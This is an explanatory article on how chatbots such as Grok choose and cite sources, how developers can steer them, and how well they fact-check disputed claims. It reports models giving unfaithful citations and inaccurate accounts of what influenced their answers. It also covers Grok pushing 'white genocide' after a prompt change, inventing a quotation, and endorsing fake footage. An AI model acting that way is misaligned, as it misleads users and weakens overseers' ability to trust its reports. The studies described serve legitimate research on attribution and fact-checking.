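# Chatbot claims about contested facts, and what happens when a developer rejects the sources

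## How a chatbot comes to state a fact and name a source

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on what is likely to follow the text so far. Whether people ask about settled or disputed facts, they mostly get a few fluent paragraphs, often with links. Those paragraphs depend on sources used to train the model and others the program fetched while answering. The company that builds the chatbot influences both, and can instruct, train or equip the model to distrust some sources.

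Among chatbots, Grok has the fullest public record of such choices. Its developer is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and the unit now goes by SpaceXAI, though its documentation for programmers still uses the old name. Musk has since announced another name, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Users can talk to Grok privately in a standalone app. On X, Musk's social network, an account called @grok replies to posts where anyone reading the thread can see the answer. xAI keeps a public repository of instructions for both the app and the X account.

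### One question, from training to link

xAI's documentation page *Citations* includes a sample answer from Grok to the question "What is xAI?" Grok wrote that Musk founded the company in March 2023, and linked to the company's own site. It wrote that xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX in February 2026, and linked to Wikipedia after that passage. It also warned of an unrelated gaming project called Xai, and linked to that project.

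Part of such an answer can come from the text used to train the model. Before a model can chat, its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. Training adjusts numbers in the network called weights, and a fact that recurs throughout the collection, such as the founder of a famous company, affects those weights. A model can therefore produce Musk's name without a search, but the weights don't record which pages the name came from. The collection also has an end date, so the weights of a model whose text stopped in 2025 contain no information about an acquisition in 2026.

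A model trained only on bulk text can continue documents but is not yet good at answering people. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer gives it example answers to imitate, then has it write its own answers and adjusts the weights to favor the ones that score well. The scores can come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check against a known answer. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) outlines this sequence for one version of Grok. The company first ran supplemental training that included curated text written by models. It then had the previous version, Grok 4.5, regenerate the example answers for the new model to imitate, used automated checks to remove bad ones, and finished with reinforcement learning, the stage that uses scores.

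All of this happens before anyone asks a question. In the model's input, the question comes after the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. These instructions typically cover tone, format and the available tools, and they can also specify which sources to trust.

The model can then call a search tool. xAI's *Web Search* describes a tool with which Grok searches the web, opens pages and extracts what looks relevant. The program places the fetched text alongside the system prompt and the question, so that the model reads all of it together. This is retrieval, and the research literature calls the whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Grok can also search posts on X, and the first two entries in xAI's sample list of sources are a user profile and a post on X. The sentence the model then writes can draw on its weights, the fetched text or both.

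Links are added last, and developers attach them in different ways. In the method that OpenAI recommends to programmers, the software gives each retrieved document a short identifier. While writing, the model adds a marker containing that identifier after a sentence, and the software turns the marker into a link. The model therefore generates the citation by the same process as the sentence before it. Cohere's *RAG Citations* explains that, by default, the Canadian developer's model finishes the entire answer before matching sources to segments of it. xAI offers both inline links and a list of every address that the search encountered, whether or not the page contributed to the answer. The inline links appear wherever the model puts them, and xAI warns that some answers will have none. xAI describes the list as giving "full traceability of the agent's information sources", which is too strong,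 because most of the listed pages may have contributed nothing to the answer.

### Why a link need not be the cause

Suppose a chatbot answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that gives Berlin as the capital. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses this example to distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the answer, and faithful if the answer depended on the document. If the model already had the answer in its weights and picked the document because it agreed, the citation is correct but not faithful. The paper calls this post-rationalization. It can also produce a more obvious error, such as citing a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

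A reader cannot tell whether a chatbot took its answer from the source it cites or only cited a source that supports the answer, because the answer and the link are identical in both cases. To find out, experimenters have to interfere with the sources, for example by swapping the evidence. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that if a model answers "Paris" with or without a passage naming Paris, the answer doesn't show whether the model used the passage. A passage naming Rome forces the model to choose between the passage and its earlier answer. They note that this swap shows only whether the model follows changed evidence, not where the original "Paris" came from.

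In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a question and five passages. Asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article on him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still among the passages. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the copied words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims. On a fourth set, drawn from the web, they moved it for 2.9%.

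Khan and Bhuyan summarize this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which slightly overstates what their test shows. They measured how often a citation moves when somebody plants bait for it, and most ordinary web pages contain none. They did show that word overlap can be enough to attract a citation. They also tested three search agents that other groups had built from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None was reliably better than the original, although the test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. That makes sense, because a reward for the right answer contains no information about which passage the answer came from.

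Work on a model's internals supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the supplied document was relevant. They copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones switched the citation on or off. Much depended on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive. So citing a source seems to be partly a separate process from producing the answer, at least for one-fact questions in a model of this size. Nobody has published an equivalent study of Grok or the other large commercial models, whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

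### Asking the model what swayed it

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven leading commercial models could report what they had relied on for an answer. The test used 1,708 short questions, about half trivia and half from a set built around popular misconceptions. Each question appeared once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one, phrased along the lines of "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". The prompt told the model to end with a line beginning "RELIED ON", naming any information it had been given that its answer depended on, or "none".

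To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they asked each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not given the suggested answer with the suggestion present, or if it gave that answer in at least three of the reruns. They dropped the remaining cases.

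When a suggestion had swayed the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 named it in 10% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in 55%. When the suggestion had made no difference, they still named it in 2%, 4%, and 23% of cases, respectively. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the suggestions that had swayed its answer and 65% of those that hadn't, so the fact that it named a suggestion was almost no evidence that the suggestion had influenced it. On a score that combines both rates, where guessing would score 0.50, the eleven models ranged from 0.50 to 0.66.

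Opus 5.5 was rarely swayed, and its 10% is about thirteen of the 126 cases in which it was influenced, so the result does not mean that the model omits its sources nine times in ten. Some of the influence may also come from phrasing, since Zhou and colleagues report that misses cluster on questions whose correct answer has an odd wording, such as "No comment", which a model gives only if somebody suggests it. The suggestions came from users, and the study did not test the commercial models on retrieved web pages, so its figures may not apply to citations in a search answer.

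In a smaller part of the study, the experimenters put an answer key in the system prompt for eight of the earlier models, which is closer to what a developer does. GPT-5 acknowledged the key in none of the 8 cases where it had changed the answer, and GPT-5 mini in none of 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged it in 92% of 40 cases. These counts are very small, and the key was labeled "for grading only", which might itself discourage disclosure. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro had acknowledged only 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers, so how often a model discloses one kind of influence is a poor guide to how often it discloses another.

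Training can improve how well a language model reports what it relied on. Zhou and colleagues retrained four open models on their own answers, correcting only the "RELIED ON" line to match what the reruns had found. For Qwen3-8B, the combined score on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. On notes in the system prompt, which were not part of the training, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.63.

### Where a developer can act on sources

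A developer can give a source more or less weight at five stages, from training the chatbot to showing the user a link. The stages differ widely in how quickly a change takes effect and how much outsiders can check.

| Point of intervention | What the developer changes | How fast | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Which documents go in, and in what proportion | Usually months, since it takes a new training run | Very little; site owners can see crawlers visit |
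| Ratings and examples in post-training | Which answers the model learns to prefer | Usually weeks, with a new model version | An outline, if the developer gives one |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | Minutes to hours | The text, if the developer publishes it or it leaks |
| Search index and ranking | Which pages a search can find, and in what order | Hours to days | Only what repeated test searches reveal |
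| Filters on results | Which sites a given search may use | At once | Nothing in the answer itself |

Retraining is quicker than it used to be. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, 2026, and a successor with a new, larger base model forty days later, according to *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), though work on that base must have begun well before. Outsiders learn little about such a training run. In the Grok 4.6 announcement, SpaceXAI wrote that it had filtered out "problematic traces" but did not define "problematic". A preference for or against newspapers could enter at that step without readers of the announcement knowing.

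Developers can quickly change a chatbot's answers by editing its system prompt, which is sometimes public. In July 2025 xAI found that Grok, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". According to a company statement reproduced by Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, xAI responded by tweaking the prompts and posting the details. It had begun publishing Grok's prompts two months earlier. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report from that time, said that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major developers to do so. But published prompts are reliable only if the developer keeps them current. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison (2025) pointed out that a sentence xAI blamed for a run of antisemitic posts appeared nowhere in the published history, and that xAI was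 updating the repository by hand.

OpenAI runs one crawler to gather training text and another for ChatGPT's search, and a site can block either one separately. A change to the search setting takes about a day to take effect. A newspaper can therefore be in the model's training data but missing from its search answers, or the reverse. If a newspaper is missing from the search answers, an outsider may not know whether the developer rejected it or the newspaper blocked the crawler.

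Search filters leave the least trace of a rejected source. xAI lets programmers who build on Grok limit a web search to up to five domains, or exclude up to five, in each request. Its example excludes grokipedia.com, the company's online encyclopedia. An excluded page never reaches the model through that search, so it cannot appear in the list of sources encountered. If a developer instead uses the system prompt to tell the model to distrust the site, the search can still return the page. The model still reads it, and it may influence the answer whether or not a link appears.

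## Contested claims and debunked claims

A contested claim is a factual claim on which informed people who have seen the evidence still disagree. A debunked claim is one that somebody has checked against good evidence and found false. A chatbot should say that a debunked claim is false, because presenting it as contested makes it look more credible than it is. It should hedge its answer about a contested claim, because presenting the claim as settled hides a real disagreement.

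Many things people argue about are neither contested nor debunked claims. Whether the United States should spend more on foreign aid is a question of values, and two people can accept the same figures and still disagree. A forecast of how many people will die by 2030 is open, because nobody can check the outcome yet. An unpopular claim may have excellent evidence. A public fight doesn't make a claim contested, since politicians can keep fighting over it long after everybody who has examined the evidence agrees.

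A claim is contested if people who know the evidence still disagree about it as worded. One weakness of this test is that it doesn't define who counts as informed. If only credentialed specialists count, a farmers' union with decades of its own records is excluded, and a developer who wants to treat a claim as settled can call the dissenters uninformed. If anyone with a strong opinion counts, every claim is contested. The test also doesn't define how much agreement is enough. Unanimity is too strict because almost any claim has a dissenter somewhere, but no lower percentage is obviously right.

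Deferring to official bodies doesn't solve the problem. Gizmodo's *These Are the Headlines That Elon Musk Says Don't Exist* (2026) says that US intelligence agencies were largely skeptical that covid-19 escaped from a lab, and endorsed the idea only after Donald Trump returned to office. The timing alone doesn't show whether the evidence changed or only the people judging it.

Looking at the dissenters' own evidence often helps. If their figures don't support the claim even when taken at face value, it matters much less whether they count as informed.

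### The "white genocide" claim

The claim is that somebody is killing white South Africans, especially white farmers, to destroy them as a group. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has accused a major party there of promoting this. The claim would be true only if there were killings on some scale with an organized intent behind them.

Few of South Africa's murders happen on farms. *Farm attacks in South Africa*, Newham and Lancaster's July 2025 policy brief for the Institute for Security Studies, reports 27,621 murders in the financial year 2023–24, of which 49 (0.2%) were on farms. Not all of the 49 victims were white farmers. The institute attributes the figure of 49 to AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group that keeps its own tally. Six of the country's 5,727 murders from January to March 2025 happened on farms and smallholdings, and one of the six victims was white.

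AfriForum disputes the police count of farm murders. The police reported one for October to December 2024, but AfriForum gave the police minister a list of eight (Ntanzi, 2025). South Africa's Ministry of Police replied in *South Africa Police Service on verification of farm murder statistics* that only one person on the list was a farm owner, which matched the official count. The Outlier, a South African data journalism site, found 96 murders in the same quarter under the broadest definition, which includes plots and smallholdings and probably workers and neighbors. The number of farm murders is therefore a contested claim, since the count for a single quarter can be one, eight or 96 depending on which victims and places are included.

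The genocide claim doesn't depend on which of these numbers is right. Even 96 is less than 2% of that quarter's murders. AfriForum's own count of farm murders fell from 37 in 2024 to 29 in 2025, although the attacks it recorded rose from 176 to 184, according to The Citizen's *Farm attacks rise as violence levels remain high*. The farmers' union TAU SA lists 2,299 farm murders since 1990 in its *Analysis of Farm Murders 1990-2024*. South Africa had almost exactly that many murders in an average month of 2023–24.

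Low totals alone don't rule out targeting, because white farmers are a small group and a campaign against them might barely show in national figures. Evidence of intent matters more. A committee of inquiry in 2003 and hearings by the South African Human Rights Commission in 2014 found no organized targeting of white people or farmers. Newham and Lancaster report that robbery is the main motive in nearly all farm attacks, and that signs of a racial or political motive, such as slogans left at the scene, are very rare. They add that an organized campaign would have left direct evidence, and that its killings would cluster around political rallies or anniversaries.

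AfriForum disagrees about motive. Its *Farm Attacks* accuses the government of ignoring decades of evidence that attacks are racially and politically motivated. This claim is narrower than the claim that there is a plan to destroy white South Africans, because some attackers could hate their victims for being white without anyone having such a plan.

In *Gerntholtz and Others v Pieterse N.O and Others* (Allie, 2025), the Western Cape High Court struck down a bequest to the Boerelegioen, a group that the judge found to be white supremacist. The man who made the will wanted his money to help ward off a white genocide, which the judge called "clearly imagined and not real". That remark is weaker evidence than it sounds, for two reasons. The case was about whether the bequest was too vague and whether it was contrary to public policy. Also, nobody appeared for the group, whose lawyer had withdrawn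 a few days before the hearing, although the judge did consider its written answers. The inquiries and the crime figures are enough to debunk the claim without the judgment.

In May 2025, a changed prompt caused Grok to bring up South Africa unasked. 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide* recorded one reply that called the genocide claims "debated" and the issue "divisive". The same reply correctly noted that official data shows farm murders as part of broader crime. People do argue publicly about the genocide claims, but a reader would reasonably take "debated" to mean that the evidence is unsettled.

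### Deaths from the USAID cuts

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid, and by March it had canceled 83% of the programs of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Musk ran the government cost-cutting team that dismantled the agency. In June 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, said that Musk had "possibly sentenced to death" 4.5 million children. According to *The kids Musk claims never died* (Kristof, 2026), Musk threatened to sue and wrote, "There is not even a single dead child!" He also wrote that his critics could not cite a single name.

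Reporters then named children who had died. NPR's *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (2026) describes the death of Abdullahi Ibrahim, a ten-year-old Nigerian with asthma. His clinic had treated him for free, and a nurse there said USAID had offset the cost. When he had a severe attack in 2025, the clinic told his parents they would have to pay for the drugs. They couldn't afford them, and he died. Kristof names Achol Deng, an eight-year-old in South Sudan born with HIV. She lost her caseworker and her medicine in the cuts and died of an infection soon afterward.

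Some cases are less direct. Another boy in NPR's story had stopped taking an earlier course of free antibiotics before his typhoid came back, so the cuts were at most one of the causes of his death. But Musk said that there were no deaths, so one good case is enough to refute him.

Musk's defense, quoted in The New Yorker (2026), is that "no validated medical funding was stopped". The administration did issue waivers for life-saving programs. But the Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank, estimates that the canceled awards had supported 2.3 million people on HIV treatment. The word "validated" also makes the defense hard to test, since Musk can say that any program that lost its funding had never been validated.

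The number of people who died is much harder to establish, because it has to be estimated with a model. A count adds up recorded deaths, while a modeled estimate compares the deaths expected without the aid with the deaths expected if the aid had continued. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the aid had continued, so even perfect death records would supply only one side of the comparison. Musk's statement that deaths in Africa went down after the cuts wouldn't settle the matter even if it were true, because deaths can fall and still be higher than they would have been with the aid.

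Brooke Nichols, a health economist at Boston University, told Global Sisters Report that she estimates deaths from the USAID cuts by multiplying the number of people who were getting a treatment through USAID by the difference in mortality with and without it. In an invented example, if 100,000 people lose a drug and their yearly risk of death rises from 2% to 10%, the model adds 8,000 deaths. Nichols launched her first tracker four days after the freeze, according to Boston University's *Tracking Anticipated Deaths from USAID Funding Cuts* (2025). She assumed that additional deaths would begin about a month after the money stopped, so the tracker was a projection from the start. At the end of July 2026, her estimate for one year without USAID was 781,343, which is not a count of recorded deaths despite its precision.

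The Center for Global Development estimates deaths by dividing the dollars cut by the cost of saving a life, which it puts at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian and food aid. The result depends heavily on the comparison year. Total spending in fiscal 2025 was down by a similar amount from 2023 and from 2024, but health aid was down $0.8 billion from 2023 and $3.1 billion from 2024, so comparing with 2024 doubles the estimated deaths. The Center also assumes that the canceled dollars were as effective as the average dollar and that nobody else replaced the money, and says both assumptions may be too pessimistic. It calls all such estimates "guesswork" but has "little doubt many people have died".

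Khanna's 4.5 million comes from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, a 2025 *Lancet* study by Cavalcanti, de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and colleagues. They compared mortality in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 with the USAID funding each country received per person. After adjusting for income, sanitation, health spending and other factors, they found that the highest level of funding was associated with 15% lower mortality overall and 32% lower mortality in children under five. From this they calculated that USAID had prevented 91.8 million deaths. They then simulated the years to 2030 twice, once with funding at its 2023 level and once with an 83% cut in 2025 and no funding afterward. The scenario with cuts had about 14 million more deaths, including 4.5 million among young children.

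| Estimate | Period | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University | One year | About 780,000 | People who lost treatment, times their added risk |
| Center for Global Development, money spent | Fiscal 2025 | 510,000 to 1.01 million | Dollars cut, times lives saved per dollar |
| Center for Global Development, money committed | Per year | 670,000 to 1.6 million | The same, for promised spending |
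| Cavalcanti and colleagues | 2025 | 1.78 million (0.97 to 2.50 million) | Funding and mortality compared across countries |
| Cavalcanti and colleagues | 2025 to 2030 | 14.05 million (8.48 to 19.66 million) | The same, with no funding from 2026 |

The *Lancet* study has drawn the most criticism. *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, calculates that about 79 million more people would have died by 2021 if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level. The study estimates that USAID alone prevented 92 million deaths. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, a journalist, objected that the world's population was aging, so the death rate would have risen if nothing had improved. Reason recalculated with age-adjusted rates and got 160 million. That makes the study's figure possible, but USAID would still account for more than half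 of the deaths prevented worldwide by all improvements combined. The 160 million also includes China and India, where USAID spent little or nothing per person.

Reason also cites a 2026 paper from the same research group on aid from all donors, which forecasts only 9.4 million deaths by 2030. The two forecasts assume different cuts. According to a later study, *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*, the 9.4 million figure assumes that aid from all donors shrinks by 11% a year. Donors gave roughly $250 billion in 2023, so by the second year that cut would exceed the roughly $35 billion USAID managed. It is hard to explain why a bigger cut would cause fewer deaths, unless USAID's money saved far more lives per dollar than other aid. It may have saved somewhat more, since so much of it went to HIV drugs and malaria programs.

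Reason's broadest criticism is that the model would attribute falling mortality to anything that rose at the same time, such as the stock market. Cavalcanti and colleagues partly answer this by running the same model on deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect. They found no significant link, whereas deaths from HIV/AIDS were 65% lower at high funding. Still, the worry about trends has some support. *I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from a simplified version of the model without the adjusting factors. Grouping countries by funding level over the whole period, as the study did, gave 13.5% lower mortality at the highest level, close to the published 15%. Grouping them separately for each year, so that a general rise in funding couldn't account for the difference, gave about 6%, which was statistically indistinguishable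 from zero. As a commenter pointed out, leaving out all the adjusting factors weakens the test. The result suggests that the 15% figure is fragile, but it doesn't show that aid had no effect.

The main model also doesn't adjust for aid from other donors, a problem Reason doesn't press. These donors often fund the same countries, so some of the effect attributed to USAID may be theirs. Cavalcanti and colleagues call their findings strong support for a causal effect but not definitive evidence. The 14 million figure also assumes that USAID funding ends completely, but it has ended only in part. One expert in NPR's story estimates that new agreements leave US health funding 23% below its earlier level in Kenya and 22% below in Nigeria. In *Elon Musk's zero accountability life*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) defends Khanna for citing the study but grants that its estimate is probably at the high end.

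None of this supports Musk's claim that nobody died. Reason's writer believes that foreign aid saves lives, and describes the Boston University and Center for Global Development estimates of hundreds of thousands of deaths in a year as "serious attempts to get at the truth". *How Many People Did DOGE Really Kill?*, Loftus's article on the conservative site The Daily Wire, questions the 4.5 million figure but calls the effects of the cuts "immediate and profound". The size of the toll for 2025 is contested, the toll for 2030 is an open forecast, and the claim that nobody died is debunked.

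People on the other side also overstate what they know. The Bulwark's *Yes, the Cuts to USAID Have Killed* lists individual deaths with a source for each, which is good evidence that people died. It then states as fact that over 500,000 children "have already died", although nobody has counted those deaths.

### A slavery post with true parts

On November 8, 2026, Musk replied to a meme on X that complained about "white guilt" over slavery, and tagged Grok to ask whether the meme's claims were true. Grok judged them "mostly accurate". Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, wrote that the exchange downplayed the Atlantic slave trade and spread racist myths about slavery in Africa, but did not check the meme's claims individually. When another user asked whether the account behind the meme was a Nazi account, Grok said yes and quoted its posts.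 Those posts are relevant to how far anyone should trust the account, but they would not make a correct date in the meme wrong.

Another of Musk's posts on the subject is misleading, though it has a factual basis. He wrote that children should be proud that "whites in the West" ended slavery. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocked After Saying Children Should Be 'Proud'* confirms that Britain's Parliament passed the Slave Trade Act in 1807 and the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. But Britain had been a major participant in the trade for centuries, and at abolition the state compensated the slave-owners, not the people they had enslaved. A reader who learns only the two dates will think of Britain mainly as the country that ended slavery.

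Grok has pointed out this kind of omission before. In August 2025, Musk credited "Anglos" with ending slavery almost entirely, and Grok criticized him for giving credit selectively, as Atlanta Black Star's *Elon Musk claims Anglos almost entirely ended slavery* (2025) reported. It also called his argument a *tu quoque*, a response to a charge that points out that others did the same. The verdict may have differed in 2026 because of the meme's wording, a newer version of Grok, or the way Musk phrased the question.

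A post like this mixes several kinds of claim. The dates are facts that anyone can look up. How much credit Britain deserves, compared with the enslaved people who resisted, is partly a question of history and partly one of judgment. Whether white people today should feel guilty is a question of values that historical evidence can't settle. A verdict of "mostly accurate" fits the dates, but readers will apply it to the conclusion as well. Basing the verdict on the share of true sentences makes this worse, since a post with nine true sentences and one false one is mostly accurate even if the false one is the reason for posting it.

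The format on X encourages single verdicts. Users tag Grok with questions such as "is this accurate?", and PolitiFact notes that its replies often run to fewer than 450 characters. That is still enough room to separate the factual claims from the moral question. For Musk's post about pride, Grok could write: "The abolition dates are right. The post leaves out that Britain traded in slaves for centuries and paid the owners, not the enslaved, when it ended slavery. Whether to feel pride or guilt is a moral question."

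### Answering each kind of claim

A chatbot should respond to a debunked claim with an assertion, meaning a statement in its own voice. If asked whether there is a white genocide in South Africa, it should say no and explain that two inquiries found no organized campaign and that robbery is the motive in nearly all farm attacks. It can add that the attacks are real and that AfriForum disputes the official count. In its May 2025 reply, Grok attributed the point that evidence is lacking to "mainstream analyses", which makes a well-supported finding sound like the opinion of one camp.

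For a contested claim, the chatbot should give the range of estimates and say who produced each figure. If a user asks how many people died because of the USAID cuts, it could say that estimates for the first year run from about 500,000 to 1.8 million, that all come from models, and that the highest relies on a disputed comparison across countries. It shouldn't average the estimates, because they measure different things over different periods. If the user asks only whether anyone died, it should say yes without hedging, even though the total is uncertain.

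A forecast's condition is as important as its number. "Fourteen million people will die by 2030" is a poor summary of a study that assumed USAID funding would end completely. A chatbot would give a better answer by stating that assumption and adding that part of the funding has continued.

Sometimes a chatbot can help most by saying what evidence would settle the question. For the USAID deaths, researchers could survey families in many districts about recent deaths, then compare districts that lost a lot of aid with similar ones that lost little. Very little such data exists so far, partly because the cuts also ended some of the data collection. Reason found one month of death records for one recipient country, Egypt, which reported 46,365 deaths in May 2025. That was fewer than a year earlier and well below the roughly 58,000 that Reason derives from the *Lancet* model. But Egypt is far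 from the poorest country that USAID funded, and some of its grant money may still have been paying for services that month. Reason expects full data from the poorest countries to take a couple more years.

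## How accurate deployed chatbots are on disputed claims, and whether people believe them

In March 2025, X began letting any user tag Grok under a post and ask whether the post was true. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, the most common message people sent the chatbot over the next six months was "@grok is this true?" Because these exchanges are public, researchers can study how a chatbot handles disputed claims in ordinary use.

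*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers English-language requests of this kind from February to September 2025, including requests to Perplexity, an AI search company whose bot also answers on X. Fact-checks made up 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics or current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. A developer's hostility to Republicans is an unlikely explanation for that result, at least for Grok.

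### Measuring a chatbot against fact-checkers

The researchers measured accuracy by fact-checker agreement, the share of claims on which a chatbot's verdict matches a professional fact-checker's. In the early draft, which Rand circulated in February 2026, Grok matched on 54.5% of ratings for a sample of 100 posts and Perplexity on 57.7%. These rates are low, but the fact-checkers matched each other only 64.0% of the time.

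Grok's agreement with fact-checkers should be compared with fact-checkers' agreement with each other, which shows how trained people perform on the same posts. In an invented example, fact-checkers choose among three verdicts, each picks the right one 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and evenly split between the two wrong verdicts. Two of them would agree on about 66% of posts. A chatbot that was right 65% of the time would agree with a given fact-checker on about 55%, and a perfect chatbot would agree on only 80%. So 54.5% agreement doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about the other 45.5%.

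Scoring chatbots by their agreement with fact-checkers rewards them for repeating any mistake the fact-checkers share, and a developer who distrusts fact-checkers has no reason to accept the score. A simple agreement rate also treats "true" versus "mixed" as the same disagreement as "true" versus "false". Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, but one said true and the other false on only 13.6%. They disagreed more mildly on the remaining third.

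The team has since revised the paper, added two authors and retitled it *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren (2026) report figures from the September 2026 version in *Fact-check?*. The number of requests in the paper fell from 1,671,841 to 1,555,275. Three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap between those two rates was 1.4 percentage points, down from 9.5 in the earlier version.

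More than half of the narrowing came from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other, so it does less to vindicate Grok than it appears to. A sample of 188 posts is also too small to show whether a gap of a few points is real. Wack and Warren attribute the 57.9% to "Grok-3", which could mean the X account or the same model accessed another way, so the two versions may not have measured the same thing.

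For the early draft, the researchers also queried Grok through its API (application programming interface), which programmers use to send questions to a model. The API versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the X account did, and about as often as fact-checkers agreed with each other. Nobody has established why the account agreed less often. The account and the API can use different models and system prompts, and the account has to fit its answer into a short public reply. Timing may also matter. Wack and Warren found that the account's median reply time in early 2026 was 59 seconds, so it often answers before anyone has published a fact-check. The API is more likely to find one if it is asked the same question weeks later.

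Their own data come from a 10% sample of requests made in January and February 2026. Across 24,439 posts, Grok rated 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and gave no verdict on 2.1%. As a check, they asked a Perplexity model about several hundred of the same posts. Among the posts it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Both rates are far above the 52.6% in the earlier study, partly because they leave out the mixed verdicts. Perplexity judged 100 of 167 posts that Grok had rated mixed to be accurate. The two chatbots therefore seem to differ mostly over which posts to rate as mixed, although they could also make the same errors.

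Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. So in most cases, a reader on X could not tell which sources Grok had used or left out.

### False claims in their first hours

From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about claims they were checking, just before publishing their article. They asked again once the article was out. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

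Grok appears in 23 of the 33 earlier entries, at least one Gemini model in 21, and ChatGPT in nine, with some entries involving several chatbots. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so these counts can't be converted into error rates. The claims had also already fooled enough people to need a fact-check. Most of the errors, 27 of the 33, concerned a picture or video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window, and Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Such questions are a small part of what people ask on X, where Wack and Warren found that 5% of answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic and 89.8% were about a stated fact.

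The chatbots' answers often improved after Full Fact published an article on a claim. All the chatbots that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected themselves, and Grok used Full Fact's article to reject a fake image of burning Jewish charity ambulances. But two Gemini models continued to call an AI-generated image of Earth real. Grok dropped a quotation it had invented from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

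OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the API, which differs from what most people use. In the study of X, the API had been the more accurate version. OpenAI added that reporters had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. If a chatbot couldn't open the picture, the test is weak evidence of how well it recognizes fakes, but the chatbot should have said that it couldn't see the picture. Google reported that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims, but it ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could find published corrections.

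Researchers had seen the same dependence on corrections a year earlier. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts from June 12 to 15, 2025, and used a language model to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. About half of those dealt with verification or misinformation. DFRLab's findings on accuracy come from a handful of viral claims, because it did not check all 130,000 posts.

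An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport drew more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Grok sometimes both confirmed and denied within the same minute that the airport had been hit. It claimed to read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. At first, 31% of its replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% placed the damage at a different airport.

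X users then added a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and did so in 67 replies that called the video inauthentic. A few later replies still called the footage real.

Grok seldom has a Community Note to draw on when it answers. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 3.3% of the posts users asked Grok about had a displayed note, and the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. Grok may also be reducing the number of notes. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected Community Notes activity from the three months before Grok's launch on X. In the three months after the launch, users requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Something else that changed at the same time could explain the drop, but if people ask Grok instead of writing notes, Grok has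 less of the evidence that makes it more accurate.

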